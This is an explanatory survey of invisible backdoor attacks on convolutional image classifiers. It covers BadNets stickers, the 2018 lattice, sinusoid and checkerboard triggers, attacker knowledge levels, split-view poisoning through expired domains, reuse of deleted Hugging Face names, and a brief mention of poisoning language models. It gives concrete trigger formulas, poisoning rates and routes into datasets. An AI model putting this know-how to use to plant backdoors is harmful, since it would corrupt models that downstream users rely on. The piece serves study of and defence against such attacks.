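# Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks: How They Are Injected and What They Trade Off

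## What a backdoor in an image classifier is, and who could plant one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Developers usually build one by training a neural network on many labelled pictures, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. A backdoor is a hidden rule in such a model. When a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model outputs a label that an attacker chose beforehand. It works normally on pictures without the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding altered pictures to the training data, without touching the model's code.

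*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations of backdoor attacks to 2017. The best known of these used visible triggers. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) proposed triggers too faint to notice and examined how much an attacker would have to know to plant them. For an attacker who knows neither the victim's data nor its model, the abstract reports an attack success rate above 90%, with an accuracy loss below 1% and about 1% of the training images altered. The abstract of the conference version, published under the same title (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2020), repeats only the success rate.

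### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network, or CNN, passes this grid through a series of layers. The early layers use filters, which are small squares of adjustable numbers called weights. As a filter slides across the image, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative results with zero. The output is a new grid with high values wherever the picture resembled the filter. One filter might respond to vertical edges, another to a patch of red. Because the same weights apply at every position, a filter can detect its pattern anywhere in the image. Later layers run filters over these new grids and respond to larger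 shapes.

In symbols, layer $i$ turns the previous layer's output $a_{i-1}$ into

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the constants and $\phi$ is the non-linear function.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) attacks a digit classifier small enough to describe in full. Its input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. Sixteen filters of five by five produce sixteen grids of 24 by 24, and averaging each two-by-two block of values shrinks those grids to 12 by 12. Another 32 filters and a second round of averaging leave 32 grids of four by four. Two fully connected layers then combine these values into ten scores, one for each digit. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the model outputs the most probable digit.

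The weights start out random, so the model's first answers are guesses. Training corrects them using a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the labelled class. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave that class 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave 1%. Gradient descent uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, the training program averages the loss over a small batch of images before each step (Liao and colleagues used batches of 128) and goes through the whole dataset several times.

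### How poisoned images teach a second rule

Training does not check whether labels are true. In a simplified example, an attacker copies 500 photographs of stop signs, adds the same pattern of faint dots to each copy, labels the copies "speed limit" and mixes them into 50,000 correctly labeled photographs. The model learns from the correctly labeled photographs that a red octagon means "stop", so at first each poisoned copy produces a large loss. Training could reduce that loss by treating all red octagons as speed limits, but the loss on the correctly labeled stop signs would then rise sharply. Because only the poisoned copies have the dots, weights that respond to the dots lower the loss on those copies and leave the rest of the loss nearly unchanged. The trained model therefore associates red octagons with "stop" and the dots with "speed limit".

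The training objective makes the same point compactly. Write $D_c$ for the clean images, $D_p$ for the images the attacker uses, $v$ for the trigger, $t$ for the target class (the answer the attacker wants) and $L$ for the loss. The victim's training program looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L(f_\theta(x),\, y) \;+\; \sum_{x\in D_p} L(f_\theta(x+v),\, t).$$

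Guo and colleagues write the objective as two sums in this way, and Liao and colleagues use an equivalent version that maximises log-probabilities. The sums are separated only for analysis, since the victim runs its ordinary training program on one mixed set of images and minimises a single total. A network with enough spare capacity can make both sums small at once, so the attack need not reduce accuracy much.

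The second sum assumes a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker relabels the poisoned images as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves every label correct and must make the model associate the trigger with the target class by other means.

Gu and colleagues found evidence of the second rule inside their networks. In the digit reader, some first-layer filters had specialised in detecting the trigger. In a larger traffic-sign model, they found no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

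### How to measure a backdoor

An attacker wants a trigger that works and a model that otherwise appears normal, but improving one can worsen the other. Attack success rate measures how well the trigger works, as the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Studies differ in which images they count. Guo and colleagues put the trigger on test images from every class except the target, whereas Liao and colleagues test only the source class, the one class whose images the attacker wants to disguise. A 95% rate under the first definition therefore means the trigger works across a wider range of images.

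Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on test images without the trigger. The accuracy loss is how much lower the backdoored model's clean accuracy is than that of a comparable model trained without poisoned images. If the comparable model scores 97.0% and the backdoored one 96.6%, the accuracy loss is 0.4 percentage points.

The attacker's outlay is the poisoning rate, the poisoned share of all training images:

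$$\alpha = \frac{|D_p|}{|D_p| + |D_c|}.$$

The poisoning rate can be low overall but high within one class. In one setting, Liao and colleagues added 6,000 poisoned images to 211,734 clean ones, a rate of 2.8%. The clean images covered 43 kinds of traffic sign, averaging about 4,900 images each, while all 6,000 poisoned images had the same target label. For a target class of average size, more than half of the training images with that label would have been poisoned. Guo and colleagues define a separate class poisoning rate for this reason.

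Finally there is the strength of the trigger. When the trigger is a perturbation mask, a set of small numbers added to the pixel values, researchers usually cap the largest of them:

$$\|v\|_\infty = \max_{i,j} |v_{ij}| \le \epsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the L-infinity norm of the mask, and $\epsilon$ is the maximum intensity change. At $\epsilon = 10$, the highest setting in most of Liao and colleagues' experiments, a pixel value of 120 can end up between 110 and 130, a shift of at most 4% of the full scale. The cap applies to each pixel separately and does not limit how many pixels change. A mask that shifts a quarter of the pixels by 10 satisfies the same bound as one that shifts all of them by 10, though the two may not be equally hard to see.

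### Adversarial examples and plain sabotage

Backdoor attacks are easy to confuse with adversarial examples because both use images with small, often invisible changes to make a classifier err. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that an honestly trained model already has, and its maker changes only the image shown to the finished model. A backdoor attacker changes the training data first and the test image later. In the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (2025), backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control of both.

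That extra access makes the attack more convenient. Many methods for adversarial examples require a new calculation for every picture, while a backdoor attacker prepares one trigger and adds it to as many pictures as needed. However, researchers have also found universal adversarial perturbations, single masks that fool a model with no backdoor on most images, and one of the two triggers in the 2018 study builds on them. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated. They reasoned that networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat inputs with those properties specially, so a backdoor is not a malfunction that better training would fix.

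Older poisoning attacks aimed to make the whole model worse. NIST calls these availability attacks and notes that routine accuracy monitoring usually exposes them. A backdoor passes that check because the victim's test images don't contain the trigger. Targeted poisoning, a third kind of attack, changes the model's predictions on a few images chosen in advance, with no trigger that would work on other images.

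### BadNets and its visible patches

Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in the original images. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger, changed the labels and trained the standard network on the enlarged dataset. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoored model's error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model trained without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label. In a harder version, where the trigger was meant to raise every digit's label by one, the model gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time.

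They then used photographs of US traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note on the sign. All three backdoored models classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and their average accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of that of a model without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

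The method is still a standard baseline. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a 3×3-pixel white square in the bottom right corner, with poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

Liao and colleagues objected that a person could spot such triggers at a glance. A reviewer looking through the training images would notice a row of stop signs with yellow squares on them and the label "speed limit", and someone watching the deployed system might notice the sticker too. A mask of small pixel changes hides the trigger in both cases, but in a dirty-label attack the reviewer can still see that a normal-looking stop sign is labeled as another sign.

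An invisible trigger is more useful to an attacker when people inspect the images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that attacks on datasets of hundreds of millions of uncurated web images have no human annotators to fool. Invisibility therefore helps most when the training dataset is small and carefully labelled, and when the trained classifier is in use and a person may see the same image it classifies.

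### What the attacker knows, and when the attacker acts

Liao and colleagues classify attackers by when they inject poisoned images and by how much they know. In injection before training, the attacker puts poisoned images in the dataset that the victim uses to train a new model from scratch. In injection during updating, the attacker adds them to the new data that the victim uses to continue training an already trained model.

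Knowledge has four levels. An attacker with full knowledge has the training data and the details of the model. "Known data" and "known model" are the two halfway cases, and with minimal knowledge the attacker has neither, only a general idea of what the model does and what sort of images it learns from. (The 2018 paper swaps the names of the halfway cases where it first defines them; its experiments use them in the sense given here.)

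| Attacker's knowledge | Injection before training | Injection during updating |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | A cloud company trains the model for a client and holds both the images and the network design | An employee who runs the retraining can open the current model and the old training images |
| Known data | The victim trains on a public dataset, and the attacker takes over websites that host part of it | The victim keeps its model private but built it from a public dataset, and now adds images from outside |
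| Known model | The victim uses a published network design on private images, some of which the attacker supplies | The victim adapts a public pretrained model with scraped photographs, and the attacker downloads the same model and posts photographs for the scraper to find |
| Minimal knowledge | The attacker knows the task and posts images that the victim may scrape | The attacker uploads images to a service that retrains on its users' pictures |

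Liao and colleagues give the malicious cloud company and the insider as examples, and they mention public datasets and pretrained models as the usual source of partial knowledge. The other routes are illustrations that fit their definitions. Their experiments cover six of the eight cells. For attacks before training, they always assume that the attacker does not know the victim's model, so they test only two levels of knowledge, known data and minimal knowledge. For attacks during updating, they test all four.

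An attacker without the victim's model can train a substitute, called a surrogate, on similar images and use it to design the trigger, so minimal knowledge is less of a handicap than it sounds. NIST calls this setting black-box and regards such attacks as the most practical because they require so few assumptions. Later work, such as *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), still classifies attackers by whether they know the data and whether they know the model. That paper considers data collection, cloud services and outsourced training as opportunities to plant a backdoor.

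Every attack in the 2018 study is a dirty-label attack, so even the attacker with minimal knowledge must get the victim to accept a wrong label along with the image. Someone who trains the model for a client can do that easily, but someone who only posts photographs online cannot if the victim's own staff label the scraped images.

A shared pretrained model does not fit neatly into the grid, because the attacker trains it and the victim downloads it. In their traffic-sign experiments, Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US model on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might, and the trigger still lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. A Swedish model derived from a clean US model lost only 2.5 points on the same triggered images. The backdoor survived retraining in a weaker form, lowering overall accuracy on triggered images rather than reliably switching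 them to one chosen class. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists later attacks on shared models that carry over to many downstream classifiers, and attacks that write the backdoor directly into the weights.

### Whether poisoned images can reach a real dataset

Carlini and colleagues investigated how an attacker could get bad images into a dataset, which most studies of poisoning assume has already happened. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because the maintainers cannot store or legally redistribute the pictures. Everyone who wants the dataset has to download the images from those addresses. Some of the websites' domain names expire after the list is made, and whoever buys one can serve a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the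 maintainer and the later user see different images for the same entry.

They checked which domains had lapsed and what it would cost to buy them. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned web images, would have cost no more than 60 dollars. The table gives some of their figures for a larger budget.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for 1,000 dollars |
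|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face (faces) | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC3M (captioned) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M (captioned) | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M (captioned) | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

People were still downloading these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains, answered every request with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched CC3M and LAION-400M for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed, and found no sign that anyone had used this attack. The one suspicious domain in CC3M belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

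Someone who buys a domain can change the images hosted there but not their captions in the dataset, so Carlini and colleagues chose image addresses whose captions already named the class they wanted. In a simulation on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, changed the model's answer on a chosen picture in 60% of cases. This was targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, because it had no reusable trigger.

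That simulation attacked a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with captions and can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) puts the poisoning rate needed for a backdoor at 0.01% for CLIP and 1% to 10% for classifiers trained on labelled images. An attacker could not get 1% of the images in any of the table's datasets for 1,000 dollars, so the cheap attack is a realistic threat to models of the CLIP type but a much weaker one to the labelled-image classifiers of the 2018 study. Less conspicuous triggers also raise the price because they need more poisoned images. In Huang and colleagues' tests with one common network, a visible patch succeeded every time at 0.01%, while a blended overlay needed 0.1% and succeeded on 76% of images.

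The percentage of training data poisoned may be the wrong measure for very large datasets. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text and found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grew with the dataset. They did not test whether image classifiers behave the same way. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that under certain conditions a single poisoned example is enough, even if the attacker knows only a few broad facts about the data, such as its size and range.

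Huang and colleagues also found what looks like a backdoor that nobody planted. CC3M contains 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption, about 0.03% of the dataset. The researchers searched for hidden triggers in their own CC3M model and in a publicly released one trained on the related dataset CC12M, and recovered patterns resembling the cake from both. When they pasted these patterns onto unrelated photographs, the models gave the cake caption as their answer 92% and 99% of the time. Such searches can also find a working patch in a model that has no backdoor, so the resemblance to the cake is better evidence than the percentages. If this is a backdoor, a few hundred repeated images in a public dataset created it, unnoticed, in a model that others download.

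The obvious remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, which lets downloaders check whether the image has changed. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues first examined have adopted such checks, but three newer ones they added later had none. Strict hash checks also discard good images that a website has only resized or re-encoded.

Hashes do not protect against insiders. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) notes that standard safeguards miss insiders, as well as outsiders who use a trusted name in a dataset repository and alter its contents. An insider apparently disrupted training at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern over it (Rogelberg, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, 2024). The company's lawsuit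 alleges sabotage by manipulating code (Insurance Journal, 2024). The case suggests that a junior employee can gain access to a training run, but it did not involve poisoned data.

For shared models, the closest evidence comes from Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. When an organisation deletes its account on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, anyone can register the old name. Unit 42 did this and uploaded its own files under the names of deleted models, which cloud platforms run by Google and Microsoft then served to users as the originals. The files contained code that opened a connection back to the researchers rather than a trained-in backdoor, but a backdoored classifier could have been distributed the same way. Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist and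 blocks their deployment.

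## Triggers made from a fixed faint pattern

An attacker who has neither the victim's data nor a surrogate model can still choose a trigger by hand. Such a trigger, called a static mask, is a faint pattern that stays the same in every image the attacker adds it to. Liao and colleagues used a lattice of slightly brightened pixels. Two later attacks used different fixed patterns. One from 2019 used soft stripes, and one from 2026 used a checkerboard of lighter and darker pixels, a pattern derived from the statistics of photographs. Both later attacks leave every label correct, which makes it harder for a network to learn the trigger.

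### The 2018 lattice

To build the lattice, the attacker divides the image area into blocks of $r$ by $r$ pixels, picks one position in the first block at random and raises the pixel there by a constant $c$. The attacker then raises the pixel at the same position in every other block and leaves the rest alone. If the chosen position is $(i_p, j_p)$, counting rows and columns from zero, the mask is

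$$v_{ij} = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } i \bmod r = i_p \text{ and } j \bmod r = j_p,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(The 2018 paper writes the condition with $i + i_p$ and $j + j_p$, which selects the same pixels when $r = 2$.) For a 4-by-4 image with $r = 2$, $c = 10$ and the top-left position, the mask is

$$v = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 & 10 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 10 & 0 & 10 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

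Four of the 16 pixels change. On a traffic-sign image of 32 by 32 pixels, the same rule raises 256 of 1,024.

A convolutional network can detect this pattern with a single two-by-two filter that has a weight of 3 at the top left and −1 in the other three places. On an evenly coloured patch, the weights cancel and the output is zero. When the filter lines up with a block of the mask, the raised pixel adds 3 × 10 = 30. One step to the side, the raised pixel is multiplied by −1 instead and adds −10. The network replaces negative results with zero, which leaves a 30 at one position in four. Liao and colleagues' traffic-sign network then keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two square, a step called max pooling, so every value in the output grid is 30. In a real photograph, edges and textures also add to the output, but their contributions vary from place to place, while the mask makes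 the same contribution 256 times.

Liao and colleagues make this argument more briefly, saying that filters quickly learn to exploit patterns among nearby pixels. They chose the lattice from experience and conceded that it might not be the best trigger, because its design doesn't depend on the images or the model. Its success rate on traffic signs ranged from 22% to 93%, depending on the setting.

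A trigger that changes more pixels can be much fainter. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) tested a detector on several invisible triggers, including a chessboard pattern that raised every other pixel by about 1.3 on the scale of 0 to 255. The experimenters added it to 1,000 pictures of cars, labelled them "truck" and mixed them into the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Across 25 trained networks, the attack's average success rate was 97.4%, and clean accuracy was 91.2%, against 91.5% without poisoning. However, the chessboard experiment allowed fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file would round to whole numbers. A second trigger, which changed only four randomly chosen pixels, needed changes of about 77 to reach a similar success rate. At lower strengths its success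 fluctuated widely, probably because some of the chosen pixels lay in noisy parts of the pictures.

### Soft stripes and correct labels

All these attacks relabel the poisoned images, so learning the trigger greatly helps the network fit the new labels. A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct, so the network can fit them from the images' ordinary content without learning the trigger. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports that an arbitrary trigger added only to correctly labelled images is ineffective on CIFAR-10 unless the attacker poisons an extreme share of the target class, such as 70%.

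According to Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, such an attacker needs the network to treat the trigger as sufficient but not necessary evidence for the target class. If the attacker poisons too few images, the network never learns the trigger, but poisoning too many makes it rely on the trigger and stop recognising clean images of that class.

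Their trigger for traffic signs was a sine wave running across the image,

$$v_{ij} = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of columns, $f$ the number of waves and $\Delta$ the strength. With $\Delta = 20$, $f = 6$ and images 32 pixels wide, the result is a set of soft vertical stripes about five pixels apart. Barni and colleagues admit that these are not perfectly invisible. They used 16 kinds of sign with about 1,000 training images each and added the stripes to 20% of the target class, which comes to about 200 images, or 1.25% of the whole training set.

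The network learned the trigger, but often not strongly enough for a faint copy to override the picture's content. Across four target signs, the attack succeeded 26% to 73% of the time with the weakest trigger used at test time and 78% to 93% of the time with the strongest. These figures overstate the attack's success across all classes, since each is an average over only the seven classes that were easiest to attack. Clean accuracy stayed above 95% in every class.

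For handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues used a ramp that brightens the image gradually from left to right by up to 30. With 30% of the target digit's images poisoned, the attack succeeded 49% to 73% of the time across four target digits, and 77% to 88% when they doubled the ramp's strength at test time. The digits have an almost uniform dark background, so a network can easily detect a gentle slope. The ramp was a poor trigger on traffic signs because photographs are full of gradual changes in brightness. A good fixed pattern therefore has to differ from what the images already contain.

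### Deriving the checkerboard

In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned this requirement into an optimisation problem. They looked for the pattern that, for a given maximum intensity change, shifts images most relative to their natural variation.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so their shared brightness varies a lot between images and their difference varies little. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation of 0.96. The variance is then 4,900 in the direction that raises both pixels together and only 100 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. Raising one by 10 and lowering the other by 10 is therefore far more unusual than raising both by 10, which is well within ordinary variation, even though the two changes are the same size.

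For a whole image, write $x$ for the vector of pixel values, $\Sigma$ for its covariance matrix and $\alpha\delta$ for the trigger, where every entry of $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues measure the separation between clean and triggered images with the Fisher discriminant ratio. It reduces each image to a single score, the weighted sum $w^\top x$, and divides the squared gap between the two groups' average scores by the sum of their variances. Adding a constant pattern moves the average and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the ratio is

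$$J(w) = \frac{(\alpha\, w^\top \delta)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which gives

$$\max_w J(w) = \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta.$$

The attacker should therefore choose the $\delta$ that maximises $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta$. The inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the most weight to directions in which photographs vary least. In the two-pixel example, the ratio is about 0.02 for the shared change and 1 for the opposed change. Theoretical results for simplified models in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) and *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) also support using low-variance directions as triggers.

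An attacker without data does not know $\Sigma$. Yang and colleagues got around this with two assumptions. They first required the trigger to change red, green and blue by the same amount, which leaves one unknown number $g_i$ per pixel. They then assumed that each pixel tends to resemble the pixels directly above, below, left and right of it, and replaced the inverse covariance with a matrix that encodes only this smoothness. The quantity to maximise becomes

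$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_i g_i^2, \qquad -1 \le g_i \le 1,$$

with positive constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$. In a Gaussian model with this inverse covariance, an image becomes less probable as the differences between its neighbouring pixels grow. A pattern with large differences between neighbours thus moves an image in a direction that photographs rarely take.

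The maximum needs no computer search. Two neighbours can differ by at most 2, so each pair contributes at most 4 to the first sum, and each pixel contributes at most 1 to the second. A pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 reaches all these limits at once:

$$g_{u,v} = (-1)^{u+v},$$

where $u$ is the row and $v$ the column. This works because the squares of a chessboard never share a colour with their direct neighbours. The only other solution is the same pattern with every sign reversed, and the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ make no difference.

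### The 4-by-4 case

Here is the checkerboard beside the 2018 lattice, with both scaled to a peak of 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} + & - & + & -\\ - & + & - & +\\ + & - & + & -\\ - & + & - & + \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A 4-by-4 grid has 24 pairs of direct neighbours, 12 horizontal and 12 vertical. In the checkerboard, every pair differs by 2, so the squared differences add up to 24 × 4 = 96. In the lattice, 12 pairs contain one raised pixel and differ by 1, so the total is 12. The checkerboard's total is eight times as large because twice as many pairs differ and each squared difference is four times as large.

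The two patterns have the same peak change, but the checkerboard alters all 16 pixels and the lattice only four. Dividing each score by the sum of the squared pixel changes gives 6 for the checkerboard and 3 for the lattice, so the checkerboard's lead falls from eightfold to twofold. The twofold lead comes from the pattern's shape, and the other factor of four comes from the checkerboard changing the image more.

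The two patterns are also related. With $r = 2$ and the top-left position, the lattice equals

$$v_{ij} = \frac{c}{4}\left[\,1 + (-1)^i + (-1)^j + (-1)^{i+j}\,\right],$$

an even brightening plus horizontal stripes, vertical stripes and a checkerboard, each at a quarter of the full strength. A lattice with $c = 10$ thus already contains a checkerboard of strength 2.5.

### How few images the checkerboard needs

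Yang and colleagues picked random training images from the target class, added the checkerboard, clipped the pixel values to the valid range and kept the labels. At test time they added the same pattern to images from all other classes. They give the pattern's strength as a fraction of the full pixel scale, so 10/255 means that a pixel's intensity changes by at most 10. Unless stated otherwise, the attacked model was ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, and each figure is an average over five training runs.

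| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of all training images | Share of target class | Strength | Attack success rate | Success with 1.5 times the strength at test time | Clean accuracy (unpoisoned model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 10/255 | 95.72% | 99.76% | 94.55% (94.14%) |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 10/255 | 96.39% | 99.48% | 76.66% (76.78%) |
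| CelebA-8 (faces in eight classes) | 20 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 10/255 | 100% | 100% | 79.24% (79.49%) |
| 100 classes of ImageNet | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 16/255 | 83.76% | 98.14% | 69.94% (70.34%) |

Models trained without poisoned images assigned at most 5.2% of triggered images to the target class, so the backdoored networks learned this response from the poisoned data. The attack's success rate stayed between 90% and 97% whichever of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was the target.

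Poisoning one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gave a success rate of 74.41%, which rose to 95.87% when the trigger's strength at test time was raised to 15/255. The trigger can also be much fainter in the poisoned images than at test time, so a reviewer of the training data would see only the fainter version. With 20 poisoned images at 4/255, the success rate was 37.47% when the test trigger was also at 4/255, and 95.92% when the attacker raised it to 10/255.

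ImageNet was harder to attack. Its photographs are larger and richer in texture, and the attack needed a stronger trigger and had to poison 40% of the target class, or 520 images. Poisoning only 460 images lowered the success rate to 59.23%, and keeping 520 but reducing the trigger strength to 12/255 lowered it to 50.34%. The poisoned images made up 0.4% of the whole training set, but an attacker who contributes only a few pictures could not poison 40% of a class.

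Yang and colleagues also tested the attack on other network designs. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, its success rate was 89% to 99% on three other convolutional networks, but 50.23% and 35.77% on two transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. With 100 poisoned images, the transformers' rates rose to 76.06% and 53.58%, and doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised both above 94%. The transformers had also learned the ordinary task less well, perhaps because CIFAR-10 is a small dataset for that design. A test with pretrained models supports this explanation. When Yang and colleagues took models already trained on ImageNet and continued training them on the poisoned ImageNet classes, the success rate was 79.21% on a transformer, close to the 82.13% and 84.51% on two convolutional networks.

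### The comparison with nine other attacks

The next table gives attack success rates for the checkerboard and nine earlier clean-label attacks. The first four columns use the numbers of poisoned images listed above, and all attacks except BAAT were held to the same maximum intensity change during training. The last column comes from a separate CIFAR-10 test in which each earlier attack used its own published settings and 500 poisoned images.

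| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 images | CIFAR-100, 50 images | CelebA-8, 20 images | ImageNet classes, 520 images | CIFAR-10, 500 images, own settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 95.72% | 96.39% | 100% | 83.76% | 100% |
| Sinusoid | 0.36% | 0.35% | 7.17% | 0.11% | 92.5% |
| Label-Consistent | 0.57% | 0.15% | 6.11% | 0.13% | 23.12% |
| Invisible Poison | 0.60% | 9.03% | 29.06% | 0.12% | 73.1% |
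| Narcissus | 0.53% | 11.42% | 8.29% | 10.25% | 50.1% |
| GenBound | 10.18% | 8.04% | 47.82% | 1.37% | 93.1% |
| Hybrid | 7.04% | 0.20% | 42.09% | 0.15% | 90.53% |
| COMBAT | 6.08% | 4.77% | 36.45% | 57.68% | 92.18% |
| Sleeper Agent (one source class only) | 0.70% | 1.00% | 36.10% | 0.00% | 61.3% |
| BAAT (edits the image content) | 34.99% | 83.30% | 37.01% | 93.40% | 95.12% |

All the rival methods except the sinusoid require the attacker to train a model or optimise something before poisoning the data. Those that rely on surrogates or heavy optimisation generally took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds to prepare their images, while the checkerboard took less than a tenth of a second. Yang and colleagues also gave the rival methods an advantage by using surrogates with the same design as the victim model.

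Still, the first four columns exaggerate the gap for an attacker with more access, because twenty poisoned images are enough for the checkerboard but too few for most of the other triggers. The sinusoid rises from 0.36% to 92.5% in the last column, where four other rivals also exceed 90%. That column isn't an even comparison either, because the checkerboard used a strength of 16/255 regardless of its rivals' settings. The results for Narcissus also depend heavily on the set-up. Zeng and colleagues reported 85.81% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 0.05% of the training images poisoned. The comparison supports only the claim that the checkerboard needs unusually few poisoned images under a tight limit on pixel changes. BAAT beat it on ImageNet, but with far more noticeable changes to the pictures.

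### Eight patterns under the same conditions

The derivation finds the pattern with the highest score, which may not be the one a network learns best. Yang and colleagues therefore tested eight patterns on CIFAR-10, each with 20 correctly labelled poisoned images and a strength of 10/255. The middle column below, calculated from the smoothness formula, gives the sum of squared neighbour differences on a 32-by-32 grid as a share of the maximum. It covers only the patterns that have a fixed rule and are the same in all three colours.

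| Pattern | Squared neighbour differences, share of maximum | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, separate for each colour | – | 0.64% |
| Random +1 or −1 at each pixel | about 50% | 4.15% |
| Optimised on the measured covariance, colours free | – | 10.23% |
| Optimised on the measured covariance, colours equal | – | 93.48% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 50% | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 50% | 84.01% |
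| Checkerboard of two-by-two blocks | 48% | 33.93% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 100% | 95.72% |

The checkerboard was the most successful pattern, but the score predicts little about the order of the others. Four patterns score about 50%, and their success rates run from 4% to 84%. Random signs and regular stripes have equal scores, yet the stripes were 14 to 20 times as successful. Regular repetition evidently helps in a way the formula does not capture. The most likely reason is the one behind the 2018 lattice: a small filter can learn a short pattern that recurs across the image, and random signs contain no such pattern. The formula also does not explain why the success rates of vertical and horizontal stripes differ by 26 percentage points.

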